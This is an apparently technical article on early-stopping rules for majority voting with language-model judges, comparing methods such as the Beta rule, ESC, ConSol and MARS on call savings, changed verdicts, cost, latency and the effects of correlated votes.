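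Sampling still ends quickly when the responses are confident but wrong. If every response gives the wrong verdict a probability of 0.97, the gambler who stakes everything needs five responses instead of 17 to reach 20 units. The error guarantee still holds, since the wrong verdict is the mode. Huang, Zhang and colleagues list this as a limitation. ASC-D also needs a fixed list of verdicts and access to the probability of each one.

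### Sharing a budget between questions

A stopping rule applied to each question separately saves votes on the clear cases, and a developer with a batch of questions can use those votes on the close ones. *Make Every Penny Count* (2024) proposes difficulty-adaptive self-consistency, which sets the number of samples for each question according to its estimated difficulty. Blend-ASC, a method by Feng, Alonso and Odonnat, instead allocates samples among the questions as the votes come in.

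Suppose a batch has 80 clear questions with θ = 0.9 and 20 close ones with θ = 0.6, and the developer can collect 700 votes in total. With seven votes on every question, the minority verdict would win on an average of 6.0 questions. With five votes on each clear question and 15 on each close one, it would win on an average of 4.9. The gain is modest because close questions need so many votes, and the example assumes that the developer already knows which questions are close.

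A program that always sends the next vote to the least settled question can waste votes on toss-ups. If θ is 0.501, the question may remain unsettled after thousands of votes that would have been more useful on other questions. The developer can prevent this by capping the number of votes per question. A shared error causes the opposite problem, because a question that the judge consistently gets wrong looks easy and receives few votes.

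Sharing also affects which error bounds apply, because the number of votes on one question depends on the votes on others. An anytime-valid bound still holds if votes on different questions are independent, since it covers any reason for stopping. A stopping boundary calculated for a cap of 16 votes does not cover a question that receives 40.

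## How many calls do the rules save, and how often do they change the verdict?

Published savings range from about 1% of calls to nearly 90% of tokens. They depend on the rule, how consistently the model answers, and how many votes the developer would otherwise have taken. Most studies report whether accuracy fell, which does not show how many verdicts changed.

### Adaptive-Consistency and ConSol

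Aggarwal and colleagues tested the Beta rule with a threshold of 0.95 on 17 datasets, using three models current in 2023. The cap was 40 samples on the 13 reasoning datasets and between 50 and 1,000 on the four coding datasets. They report that the rule cut the number of samples by a factor of 3.3 on average and lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

| | Accuracy, full vote | Accuracy, Beta rule | Average samples | Reported reduction | Ratio of the averages |
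|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 76.4% | 76.2% | 10.0 of 40 | 4.4× | 4.0× |
| Vicuna-13B | 54.0% | 54.1% | 21.7 of 40 | 1.9× | 1.8× |
| code-davinci-002 | 69.7% | 69.8% | 49.4 of 104.1 | 3.4× | 2.1× |
| Mathematics | 73.2% | 73.1% | 13.8 of 40 | 3.3× | 2.9× |
| Commonsense | 66.0% | 65.8% | 15.8 of 40 | 2.9× | 2.5× |
| Symbolic reasoning | 72.8% | 72.8% | 13.1 of 40 | 3.8× | 3.1× |
| Coding | 35.2% | 35.6% | 173.6 of 312.5 | 2.4× | 1.8× |

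The rule depends only on vote counts, so Vicuna-13B needed twice as many samples as GPT-3.5-Turbo because its answers agreed less often.

Every reported reduction is larger than the average sample counts imply. For mathematics, the reported reduction is 3.3 times, but 40 divided by 13.8 is 2.9. This is probably because Aggarwal and colleagues calculated a ratio for each dataset and then averaged the ratios, which gives extra weight to the datasets where the rule saves the most samples. For example, if a rule uses 5 of 40 samples on one dataset and 20 of 40 on another, the ratios are 8 and 2, which average 5, but the rule has used 25 of 80 samples overall, a reduction of 3.2 times.

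The gap is widest for code-davinci-002, because its average of 104.1 samples covers datasets with very different caps. The coding dataset CodeContests had a cap of 1,000 and accounts for 56% of that average. A developer predicting a bill should use the ratio of the totals, which gives a saving of about 65% for mathematics.

Lee and colleagues compared ConSol with 40-vote self-consistency in 2025. These are the results for its basic version, the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), and for the Beta rule:

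| Benchmark and model | Accuracy, 40 votes | Accuracy, ConSol | Tokens saved, ConSol | Accuracy, Beta rule | Tokens saved, Beta rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, o3-mini low effort | 70.0% | 80.0% | 63.9% | 70.0% | 47.9% |
| AIME 2024, o3-mini medium effort | 90.0% | 90.0% | 84.8% | 90.0% | 62.8% |
| AIME 2024, o3-mini high effort | 96.7% | 96.7% | 84.5% | 96.7% | 64.6% |
| GPQA Diamond, o3-mini low effort | 68.2% | 66.7% | 86.2% | 67.2% | 70.1% |
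| GSM maths, GPT-4o mini | 94.2% | 93.5% | 88.6% | 94.2% | 82.8% |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 percentage points. The apparent ten-point gain at low effort is three problems, and unchanged accuracy at medium effort means both methods solved 27. GPQA Diamond has 198 science questions, so the drop from 68.2% to 66.7% is also three questions. The mixture version of ConSol scored 70.2% on the same questions, four more correct than the full vote. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

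ConSol saved more calls than the Beta rule largely because it stops on weaker evidence, a lead of three votes. This barely lowered its benchmark scores because o3-mini usually gave one answer much more often than any other. A developer could get similar savings from the Beta rule by lowering its threshold.

### Changed verdicts on the same votes

A fair comparison applies every rule to the same votes. Li and Li did this with their 2,000 stored runs of 16 votes on multiple-choice questions.

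They also tested stochastic curtailment. This rule uses the votes so far to estimate the probability of each answer, then calculates the chance that continuing to the cap would change the winner. It stops once that chance is low enough. With one weak prior, it stopped after the first vote every time, so its results in that case are those of a single vote.

| Rule | Calls saved | Changed answers, of 2,000 | Net change in correct answers |
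|---|---|---|---|
| Exact locking | 28.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Beta rule, 0.99 | 25.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Beta rule, 0.95 | 40.8% | 6 | +2 |
| Beta rule, 0.90 | 51.7% | 31 | +2 |
| ESC, window of eight | 15.3% | 0 | 0 |
| ESC, window of four | 37.2% | 9 | +1 |
| Curtailment, 0.5% limit | 55.8% | 42 | −1 |
| Curtailment, 5% limit | 72.5% | 157 | −29 |
| A single vote | 93.75% | 614 | −112 |

The Beta rule at 0.95 saved 12 percentage points more than exact locking and changed 0.3% of the answers. At 0.99 it saved less than exact locking, but in a later test with new inputs it used fewer calls than locking on two of three tasks. Only exact locking is guaranteed not to change an answer, even though the table may show zero changes for other rules. Li and Li put the upper limit on the change rate at 1.83% for rules that changed no answers, because the 2,000 runs cover only 200 questions.

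Curtailment changed more answers than its limits suggest, 2.1% with a limit of 0.5% and 7.85% with a limit of 5%. The limits would hold if the program used the true answer probabilities, but it estimates them from only a few votes, and those estimates are poor.

Li and Li checked three of the statistical rules on a larger set of 1,200 multiple-choice questions, again with a cap of 16. With Qwen3.5-4B, the Beta rule changed one answer, ESC with a window of four changed six, and the learned-prior rule of Huang, Ma and Zhou changed 22. With the smaller Qwen3.5-2B, the same rules changed one, one and 11 answers. With the learned-prior rule, Qwen3.5-4B got nine fewer questions right, a drop of 0.75 percentage points, but the rule also saved the most request time in a separate timing test.

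A program can check both exact locking and a statistical rule after each vote and stop when either condition holds. Once the result is locked, the leader stays ahead until the cap, so adding the lock never changes the verdict that the statistical rule would return. For a pass/fail judge that gives its more likely verdict with probability θ = 0.6, the Beta rule averages 12.8 votes with a cap of 16. Adding the lock reduces this to 11.3, if the more likely verdict wins ties.

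### Changes that cancel out

The curtailment rule with the 0.5% limit changed 42 answers, but the number of correct answers fell by only one. A changed answer can go from right to wrong, from wrong to right, or from one wrong answer to another. Accuracy measures only the difference between the first two, so

change in correct answers = (wrong to right) − (right to wrong).

The third kind of change, from one wrong option to another, has no effect on accuracy. It had many chances to occur in these runs, because the full vote was wrong more often than it was right and many of the multiple-choice questions had several wrong options.

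With a pass/fail judge, every changed verdict goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and these changes can cancel out in the overall accuracy. If early stopping changes 40 of 1,000 verdicts and accuracy stays the same, then 20 verdicts became correct and 20 became wrong. A developer who wants to know the effect on individual cases has to count the changed verdicts directly.

For a pass/fail judge with a cap of 16 calls and a coin toss to settle ties, we calculate that the Beta rule would change the verdict in 1.6% of runs at θ = 0.6. Early stopping replaces the judge's more likely verdict with the less likely one in 1.0% of runs and does the opposite in 0.6%, so the more likely verdict wins only 0.4 percentage points less often. The verdict changes most often, in 2.0% of runs, when the judge is equally likely to return either verdict. At θ = 0.9 it changes in about 0.01% of runs.

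These rates are much lower than the rule's risk of a minority stop, because the full vote would usually have produced the same minority verdict. The full vote is itself unreliable on close questions. At θ = 0.6, two separate 16-vote majorities would disagree 34% of the time.

Li and Li's test of three new tasks, with 48 inputs each, shows the same kind of variation. On two of the tasks, the number of correct answers differed by one between two separate 16-vote runs. None of the 432 runs of the Beta rule and ESC on those inputs gave a different answer from the full vote it was compared with.

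### Compared with how many votes?

The saving is measured as a share of the cap, so raising the cap makes it look larger even if the rule uses the same number of votes. At θ = 0.9, the Beta rule averages 5.6 votes whether the cap is 16 or 40, which is a saving of 65% with the lower cap and 86% with the higher one.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this in a simulation of BARS, their own stopping rule. On the easiest simulated questions, where one answer had a probability of 0.8 and no other had more than 0.025, BARS made no errors and used 14 samples on average. They report this as a 93% reduction compared with a fixed vote of 200 samples. But a fixed vote of 14 would have been wrong less than once in 5,000 questions, so a smaller cap would have saved as many samples on these questions as the rule did.

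The more useful comparison is with a fixed number of votes that costs the same. Liu and colleagues provide the data for this in a separate test, where they applied many rules to the same stored responses. Qwen2.5-7B answered 80 GSM8K problems and 80 harder MATH problems, with 16 responses to each:

| Rule | GSM8K: average votes | GSM8K: accuracy | MATH: average votes | MATH: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
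| Fixed 4 | 4 | 86.2% | 4 | 62.5% |
| Fixed 8 | 8 | 88.8% | 8 | 70.0% |
| Fixed 16 | 16 | 88.8% | 16 | 73.8% |
| DASE, simplified | 2.91 | 88.8% | 4.14 | 72.5% |
| ESC, window of three | 4.26 | 88.8% | 6.04 | 73.8% |
| ESC, window of four | 6.34 | 88.8% | 8.66 | 73.8% |
| CGES, simplified, 0.9 | 11.00 | 88.8% | 15.00 | 73.8% |
| MMC, simplified | 15.81 | 88.8% | 15.82 | 73.8% |

On GSM8K, ESC with a window of three used 73% fewer votes than a fixed 16. But eight fixed votes were just as accurate as 16, and ESC used 47% fewer votes than eight. With four fixed votes, almost the same number as ESC used, the model got two fewer problems right than with ESC.

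Adaptive stopping helped more on MATH, where the problems varied more in difficulty. DASE, a rule that stops once one answer has a large enough share of the votes, got eight more problems right than four fixed votes, with about the same number of calls. It also got two more right than eight fixed votes. Each problem counts for 1.25 percentage points in these tests, so the eight-problem gap is notable, but the small differences between the adaptive rules mean little.

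Some rules in the table also differ from the original methods of the same name. Liu and colleagues had only the stored answers, so they ran CGES without its confidence scores, DASE without its rounds of deliberation and MMC with a simpler bound instead of its bets. Their version of ESC checks the latest three or four votes after every vote instead of drawing separate windows, so it can stop sooner than the original. BARS gives no answer to some questions, which makes its accuracy hard to compare with that of the other rules.

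Aggarwal and colleagues also report that the Beta rule was more accurate on every dataset than a fixed vote with the same average number of samples, by up to five percentage points.

For a pass/fail judge, we can calculate the benefit of the Beta rule at equal cost. The table gives the share of questions on which the judge's less likely verdict wins, with a cap of 16 for the Beta rule and a coin toss for ties:

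| Questions | Beta rule: average votes | Beta rule: less likely verdict wins | Fixed vote | Fixed vote: less likely verdict wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All with θ = 0.9 | 5.6 | 0.01% | 5 | 0.9% |
| All with θ = 0.6 | 12.8 | 21.7% | 13 | 22.9% |
| 80% with θ = 0.9, 20% with θ = 0.6 | 7.0 | 4.4% | 7 | 6.0% |

When every question is close, the rule is barely better than a fixed vote because most runs continue to the cap. When every question is clear, the Beta rule reduces an error rate that was already below 1%, and a developer who can accept that rate could take five votes instead. In the mixed set, the rule takes fewer votes on the clear questions and more on the close ones. A fixed vote would need 15 votes per question to do as well, more than twice the Beta rule's average.

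A developer should therefore collect full sets of votes on a sample of real questions and find the smallest fixed number of votes that gives acceptable results. The saving from adaptive stopping is any further reduction in calls below that number.

### Tokens and money

Li and Li's token test of exact locking, on 100 maths problems with a cap of 32, also covered two statistical rules. These too saved a smaller share of tokens than of calls:

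| Rule | Qwen3-14B: calls saved | Qwen3-14B: tokens saved | Qwen3-8B: calls saved | Qwen3-8B: tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta rule, 0.95 | 84.5% | 78.4% | 83.0% | 77.1% |
| ESC, window of eight | 70.0% | 62.0% | 67.0% | 58.0% |

Neither rule changed the answer in any of the 200 runs per model. The same Beta rule had saved only 40.8% of calls in the multiple-choice test. The main differences here are a cap twice as high and models that agreed on almost every answer. The Beta rule usually stopped after four votes, the fewest it allows.

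Setting up a rule can also use tokens. Before applying the learned prior, Li and Li collected eight responses to each of 32 development questions, or 256 calls. They then tested the rule on 32 other questions, for which a full vote would have taken 512 calls. With Qwen3.5-2B, the preparation and the test together used more tokens than the full vote. On a large enough set of questions, the rule would save more tokens than the preparation used.

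The prompt accounts for more of the cost for a judge than for a maths solver, because a judge may read a long answer and reply with a few sentences. Suppose the prompt has 2,000 tokens, each response has 200, and a response token costs five times as much as a prompt token. Each separate call then costs as much as 3,000 prompt tokens, and sixteen calls cost as much as 48,000. The Beta rule averages 5.6 calls at θ = 0.9, which reduces the cost to 16,800, a saving of 65%.

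Some providers can return several responses to one request and charge for the prompt only once. All 16 votes then cost 2,000 + 16 × 1,000 = 18,000 units, and drawing votes one at a time saves only 7%. Discounts for repeated prompts narrow the difference. The developer therefore needs to compare the actual price of drawing votes one at a time with the lowest available price for all 16.

### Waiting time

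If each call waits for the previous one, a rule that uses six votes takes roughly six times as long as a single call. Sending all the calls at once is faster but saves none of them. Sending them in batches is a compromise, but it can still make calls that the rule didn't need.

Li and Li timed these options with Qwen3.5-4B on one graphics processor, using 48 new inputs for each of three tasks. The tasks were sorting 16 words, answering multiple-choice questions and finding shortest paths. Every method except the last sent calls in batches of four:

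| Method | Sorting: calls | Sorting: seconds | Multiple choice: calls | Multiple choice: seconds | Shortest paths: calls | Shortest paths: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 votes | 16.0 | 100.4 | 16.0 | 113.1 | 16.0 | 342.6 |
| Exact locking | 14.5 | 90.8 | 11.8 | 88.7 | 13.5 | 289.5 |
| ESC, window of four | 15.4 | 97.2 | 6.9 | 65.2 | 13.6 | 292.6 |
| Beta rule, 0.95 | 13.5 | 86.2 | 6.3 | 58.0 | 10.9 | 235.0 |
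| All 16 at once | 16.0 | 35.7 | 16.0 | 39.7 | 16.0 | 89.4 |

On the multiple-choice questions, the Beta rule used 60% fewer calls than the full vote in batches of four and took 49% less time, but the full parallel vote was still faster. On the sorting task, the answers agreed less often, so none of the stopping rules saved much.

These times assume that inputs are processed one at a time. A developer with thousands of questions can keep the hardware busy by processing many questions in parallel, while drawing the votes on each question one after another. The time for the whole job then depends on total computation, so saving calls shortens it. Drawing all the votes in parallel is most attractive when someone is waiting for a single verdict.

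Calls can be sent in batches without wasting any. Before each round, ConSol calculates how many more votes it would take to end the sampling if they all went to the leading answer, and sends that many calls together. Sampling could not have stopped with fewer. Lee and colleagues report that this usually meant two or three calls per round.

The same method works for the Beta rule. The first round for a pass/fail judge has four calls, because the rule can stop no earlier than after four unanimous votes. If the votes split 3–1, the next stopping point is 6–1, so the second round has three calls; if they split 2–2, the next is 8–2, so the second round has six. At θ = 0.9 and a cap of 16, the rule still uses 5.6 votes on average but needs only about 1.5 rounds. If the provider charges for the prompt once per round, the cost in the earlier example falls to about 8,600 units, less than half the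 price of 16 votes in one request.

### Stopping responses midway

All the rules so far count finished responses. *MARS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts all the responses together and stops them before they finish. This suits models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning, because they often have a provisional answer long before the end.

Every 2,048 tokens, the program copies each unfinished response and adds a short instruction to the copy, asking the model to answer now. It records the answer as a provisional vote, which can change until the original response finishes. If a response switches from the leading answer to a rival, the leader's margin over that rival falls by two votes. If it switches to the rival from a third answer, the margin falls by one. If a response leaves the rival, the margin grows by at least one.

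MARS estimates how likely each response is to change its answer, using features such as how often the answer has changed and how long the current one has lasted. It learns how these features relate to such changes from 16 completed responses to the same question. It then calculates how much the leader's advantage is expected to shrink, on the pessimistic assumption that every change helps the same rival. It stops when the leader's advantage over each rival, including one that has not yet appeared, is at least as large as the expected loss.

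Suppose 512 responses are still running, with 300 provisional votes for the leader, 150 for its main rival and 62 for other answers. If each response has a 20% chance of switching, the expected reduction in the lead is 0.2 × (2 × 300 + 62 − 150), or about 102 votes. That is less than the current lead of 150, so this check passes.

To limit the chance of a changed answer to 5%, the paper's theorem requires the leader to have an extra safety margin of about 97 votes in this example, so sampling would continue. The theorem also assumes that the switching probabilities are correct and that responses switch independently. In practice, Chen and colleagues leave out the extra margin and scale down the assumed damage according to what happened in the 16 completed responses, so the version they tested has no proven limit on the chance of a changed answer.

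The MARS experiments used three reasoning models, each tested on three sets of 30 competition maths problems. Each simulated vote drew 512 responses from a pool of 4,096 complete responses to the same problem. MARS saved between 25% and 47% of tokens across the nine combinations of model and problem set. Accuracy was unchanged in seven combinations, fell from 90.9% to 90.3% in one and rose from 86.9% to 87.7% in the other. Adding MARS to DeepConf, which already discards low-confidence responses, saved a further 14% to 29% of tokens.

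Parallel-Probe, a simpler rule, did much worse. It stops when the provisional majority has not changed for several checks, and drops responses that keep disagreeing with that majority. It was designed to check every 500 tokens, but Chen and colleagues checked every 2,048, so they required fewer unchanged checks to cover a similar number of tokens. With these settings, the accuracy of an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on the HMMT problems fell from 70.0% to 34.6%. In one of those problems, 89% of the responses initially supported a wrong answer, and the correct one took the lead only about halfway through. A stable majority of unfinished responses can therefore mislead in a way that a majority of finished ones can't, because the same responses may later switch to the correct answer.

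The reported savings need adjusting before a developer can use them to predict a bill. Chen and colleagues average the percentage saved on each problem, so a short, easy problem counts as much as a long one. They also leave out the tokens spent on provisional answers, up to 50 per check, which would add at most about 2.4% to the tokens generated. The main results compare MARS with a full vote of 512 responses. Generating only 256 responses would save about half the tokens without any stopping rule, and might be just as accurate on many of the problems.

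Stopping responses midway can reduce both tokens and waiting time, whereas drawing fewer complete responses usually means waiting between them. But the published procedure finishes its 16 learning responses before it starts the main set, which could offset much of the time saved. The method would also save little for a judge that explains its verdict in a few hundred tokens, because every response would be complete before the first check.

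## Are repeated votes from one model independent?

Separate calls with the same prompt give independent votes on any one question, yet studies of repeated sampling report strong correlations between votes. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations of 0.45 to 0.79 for three models with seven or eight billion parameters, on maths problems, questions about text and yes/no questions. These correlations come from differences between questions, so they are compatible with independent votes on each question. They limit how often the majority verdict is right, but a stopping rule can still find the verdict the judge is most likely to give. However, the error limits of most stopping rules no longer hold if votes on the same question influence each other.

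### Correlation across questions

Let q be the chance that a vote on a given question is correct. It equals θ if the judge's more likely verdict is right, and 1 − θ if that verdict is wrong. In the earlier example of a judge with q = 0.9 on three quarters of questions and q = 0.1 on the rest, a vote is right 70% of the time, but after one wrong vote the chance that the next is right falls to 30%. It falls because a wrong vote makes it more likely that the question is one with q = 0.1, not because the first vote affects the second.

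The vote correlation ρ measures this effect over many questions. If p is the average of q, then

ρ = Var(q) / (p(1 − p)).

It is zero if q is the same on every question, and one if the judge is always right on some questions and always wrong on the others. For the judge above it is 0.57.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, measured correlation across questions separately from dependence between responses to the same question. In a public collection with 10,000 independent responses per maths question, differences between questions alone produced correlations of 0.41 to 0.61. They tested for dependence within a question using five sessions in which Llama-3.2-1B answered the same 500 questions 256 times each. If something in a session affected all its responses, the share of correct answers to a question would vary between sessions by more than expected by chance. The variation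 barely exceeded that level, and the estimated correlation was 0.0007. At 16 votes, that would increase the variance of the vote share on one question by about 1%. The result covers one small model at one setting, so it does not rule out dependence in other systems.

### The effective number of votes

Suppose the judge votes N times on a question picked at random, and V is the share of votes that are correct. Each vote has variance p(1 − p), and each pair of votes has covariance ρp(1 − p). The variance of the total is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances. Dividing by N² gives

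Var(V) = p(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N.

With independent votes the variance would be p(1 − p) / N. The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes that would give the same variance as the correlated ones:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

As N grows, the equivalent number of independent votes approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.3, four votes are worth 2.1 independent ones, 16 are worth 2.9, and the ceiling is 3.3. Yu and colleagues calculate that 32 votes from Qwen2.5-7B on the GSM8K maths problems were worth 1.67 independent votes.

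The formula comes from survey sampling, where people in the same household tend to give similar answers, so interviewing all of them provides less information than interviewing the same number of strangers. It is the right formula for estimating a judge's average accuracy on a test set. With ρ = 0.3, 16 votes on each of 100 questions estimate that average about as precisely as one vote on each of 291 questions. Bay and Yearick therefore recommend spending an evaluation budget on more questions once each question has about 1/ρ votes.

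### Why a stopping rule should not use this number

The variance of the vote share has two parts:

Var(V) = average of q(1 − q) / N + Var(q).

The first part is the chance variation in the votes on one question, and it shrinks towards zero as votes accumulate. The second part is the variation between questions, which causes the ceiling because more votes on the same question cannot reduce it. With p = 0.7, ρ = 0.3 and 16 votes, the second part makes up 87% of the variance.

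A stopping rule works on one question at a time, and q is fixed for that question. Only chance variation can make the rule pick the wrong mode, and additional votes reduce that variation at the usual rate for independent draws, so the rule needs no correction for correlation across questions.

A developer who discounted votes for correlation would waste many calls. Suppose the Beta rule counted a unanimous run of N votes as only N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) votes. With ρ = 0.3, 16 unanimous votes would count as 2.9 and give a posterior of 0.933, below the 0.95 needed to stop. The rule would need 680 unanimous votes to stop, instead of four. At the correlations that Yu and colleagues measured, it would never stop early. The extra votes would not protect against shared errors either.

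Yu and colleagues use the effective number to choose one fixed number of votes for a whole set of questions. They estimate ρ from four votes per question, then choose the number of votes at which one more would add less than 0.025 to the effective number. This gave between four and ten votes, depending on the model and task, with 96% to 103% of the accuracy of 32 votes. However, the method gives close and clear questions the same number of votes, and ρ alone does not show how many questions are close.

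### When more votes stop helping

In Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, a theorem gives the error rate that majority voting approaches when votes share a common cause. For a single judge, the common cause is the question itself, together with the prompt and the model's training. On each question, the share of correct votes approaches q as votes accumulate. The majority therefore becomes right if q is above one half and wrong if q is below it. Averaged over questions, the chance that the majority is wrong approaches

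the share of questions with q < ½,

provided no question has q exactly equal to one half.

Correlation does not always make this limit positive. If q is above one half on every question, majority voting still approaches perfect accuracy, however much q varies. Two judges can therefore have the same average accuracy and the same vote correlation, but very different limits:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
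|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct vote | 0.55 on 2/3 of questions, 1 on 1/3 | 0.8 on 9/11 of questions, 0.25 on 2/11 |
| Average accuracy of one vote | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Vote correlation | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Ceiling on the effective number of votes | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Majority wrong with unlimited votes | 0% | 18% |

Bay and Yearick offer an approximation that needs only p and ρ and assumes that q roughly follows a bell curve. It gives a limit of 17% for both judges, which is close for Judge B but badly wrong for Judge A. Yu and colleagues' method would likewise give both judges 23 votes. After 23 votes, Judge A's majority would still be wrong on about 21% of questions, although more votes would eventually correct nearly all of these errors.

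The one-half threshold applies when there are two possible verdicts. When there are many possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes because the wrong votes are split among the other answers. Llama-3.2-1B answered 500 maths problems. More than half of its responses were correct on only 20% of the problems, but the correct answer was the most common one on 45%.

The limit also isn't always the lowest possible error rate. If q is 0.9 on 60% of questions and 0.45 on the other 40%, a single vote is wrong 28% of the time, while the majority's error rate approaches 40%. This is because the judge's mode is wrong on the second group, but a single vote is still right 45% of the time. A rule that stopped early would then be more accurate than the full vote, even though it made more minority stops.

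### A worked example

The beta-binomial model describes how q might vary in a realistic set of questions. It assumes that q follows a Beta distribution with parameters a and b, and that the votes on each question are independent draws with that q. The average accuracy and the vote correlation are then

p = a / (a + b) and ρ = 1 / (a + b + 1).

Suppose p is 0.7 and ρ is 0.3, which gives a = 1.633 and b = 0.7. The developer stops if the first four votes agree, as the Beta rule does. To find the chance that all four are wrong, we multiply the chance that each vote is wrong, given that the earlier ones were:

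b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × (b + 2)/(a + b + 2) × (b + 3)/(a + b + 3)

= 0.30 × 0.51 × 0.62 × 0.69 = 6.6%.

The first vote is wrong 30% of the time, but after three wrong votes the fourth is wrong 69% of the time, because the question is probably hard. All four votes are wrong 6.6% of the time and right 40.3% of the time (the same calculation with a and b swapped). About 14% of unanimous runs are therefore wrong (6.6 out of 46.9).

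If q were 0.7 on every question, the probability of four wrong votes would be 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, and only 3.3% of unanimous runs would be wrong. A developer who knew the average accuracy but ignored the differences between questions would underestimate the error rate by a factor of four.

About 91% of the wrong unanimous runs occur on questions where the judge's most likely verdict is wrong. Only 2.2% of all unanimous runs select a verdict other than the judge's most likely one. The stopping rule therefore reliably finds the judge's most likely verdict, and most of the errors come from the judge.

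The mode is wrong on 22.7% of questions, which is the area under the Beta distribution below one half. In this example, no rule that uses only vote counts can have a lower error rate over the whole set of questions. Even a developer who knew exactly how consistent the judge was on a question could do no better than return the mode, because right modes outnumber wrong ones at every level of consistency. When the judge gives the same verdict 90% of the time, that verdict is right nearly eight times as often as it is wrong. At 60% consistency, it is right about 1.5 times as often as it is wrong.

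Here is how the number of votes changes the results, with a coin toss to settle ties:

| Votes | Majority wrong, q varies | Majority wrong, q always 0.7 | Unanimous votes wrong, q varies | Unanimous votes wrong, q always 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 21.6% | 14.1% | 3.3% |
| 8 | 24.9% | 12.6% | 8.4% | 0.1% |
| 16 | 23.8% | 5.0% | 4.8% | 0.0001% |

When q varies, going from one vote to 16 reduces error by 6.2 percentage points, and unlimited votes would reduce it by only 1.1 more. A longer unanimous run is more trustworthy only because it singles out questions on which the judge is very consistent. Reaching 95% confidence that a verdict is *correct* would take 16 unanimous votes, which only 19% of questions would produce. Under the Beta rule, four unanimous votes are enough for 95% confidence that the verdict is the *mode*.

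The full Beta rule, which can also stop later at scores such as 6–1, does slightly worse than stopping after four unanimous votes. With a cap of 16 votes, it would stop early on 76% of these questions, and 18% of those early verdicts would be wrong.

Yu and colleagues' results support using the beta-binomial model for averages. They compared its predictions with the actual accuracy of 32-vote majorities on GSM8K, counting a question as right only if more than half the votes were correct. The predictions were within 1.5 percentage points for all three language models. Using the same q for every question gave much larger errors. It predicted 100% accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B, which actually reached 81.9%, and 20.6% for Mistral-7B, which reached 42.4% and whose single responses were right about 43% of the time.

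That comparison fitted the model to the same votes it then predicted. In a stricter test, Yu and colleagues fitted it to four votes per question on half the questions and predicted the results on the other half. The average error at 32 votes was 3.3 to 4.8 points, compared with 18 to 24 for the calculation with a single q. The test did not check the model's predictions for unanimous runs, which depend more on the assumed shape of the distribution. A developer also needs questions with known answers to estimate p and ρ.

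### Votes that affect each other

Votes on one question can also be dependent, which can make a stopping rule return a verdict other than the mode. The simplest cause is caching. DSPy's *Language Models* explains that DSPy, a framework for building language-model programs, stores responses by default, so repeating a call returns the same output. A developer who requested 16 votes this way would receive one vote and 15 copies of it. At θ = 0.6, the first vote is for the less likely verdict 40% of the time, and every vote that any stopping rule counted would then be for that verdict.

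Software can prevent this by giving each repeat its own label. DSPy returns a fresh response if the developer gives each call a unique "rollout" number and sets a non-zero temperature. Inspect, an evaluation framework from UK AISI, includes the number of the repeat in the key it uses to look up stored responses, so repeats do not share a stored response. A model given the same prompt, settings and random seed will often produce the same response, so each vote on a question also needs its own seed, though the developer can reuse the list of 16 seeds on the next question.

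Partial copying is harder to notice. Suppose each call after the first has a 50% chance of repeating a randomly chosen earlier verdict. This could happen if a cache works intermittently, or if the developer asks again in the same conversation and the judge's previous verdicts influence its next one. With θ = 0.6, the chance that the first four votes all go to the less likely verdict is 0.4 × 0.7³, or 13.7%, compared with 2.6% for independent votes. Further votes would slowly correct the early run, but the Beta rule stops before drawing them.

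Further votes cannot correct the error when all the responses share one opening passage. Suppose 62.5% of openings lead to "pass" nine times out of ten, and the rest lead to "fail" nine times out of ten. If each response has its own opening, "pass" has a probability of 0.6 and is the mode. If the model writes one opening and samples every response from it, the votes quickly settle on whichever verdict that opening favours. The chance of stopping on "fail" is then:

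| Rule | New opening for each vote | One opening for all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Beta rule, 0.95, cap of 16 | 4.7% | 37.2% |
| ESC, window of five, cap of 16 | 2.8% | 34.9% |
| ConSol (lead of three), no cap | 22.9% | 37.5% |
| SPRT (lead of eight), no cap | 3.8% | 37.5% |
| PPR, δ = 0.05, no cap | at most 2.5% | 37.5% |

Even PPR's anytime-valid limit fails here, because the betting argument behind it requires a bet on "fail" to be fair or unfavourable whenever "pass" is the mode. After an opening that favours "fail", the next vote is "fail" nine times out of ten, so a gambler makes money by betting on "fail" even when "pass" is the mode. The rule still finds the most likely verdict for that opening, but it may not be the most likely one for the question.

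Exact locking still reproduces the full-cap vote in all these cases, but that vote is just as unreliable. With one shared opening, a 16-vote majority would also be "fail" more than a third of the time.

The effective number of votes is more relevant here, since the correlation is between votes on the same question. In the shared-opening example that correlation is 0.625, so any number of votes is worth at most 1.6 independent ones. But the developer would need to know the correlation to calculate the effective number, and discounting the vote count would not restore the rules' error limits. It is safer to generate a new opening for each vote, or to treat all the responses from one opening as a single vote.

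*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) shows how strongly dependence can affect agreement. Thirty copies of Qwen2.5-7B first answered each problem separately, then revised their answers twice after reading one another's. In a comparison run, each copy saw only its own earlier answer. On the GSM-Hard maths problems, all 30 copies agreed on 47% of problems when they could read the others' answers, compared with 12% when they could not. They agreed on a wrong answer on 26% of problems, compared with 3%. The final majority was no more accurate when the copies read one another's answers (26.4%, compared with 28.2%). A rule that stops when all copies agree would therefore have stopped on wrong answers more often.

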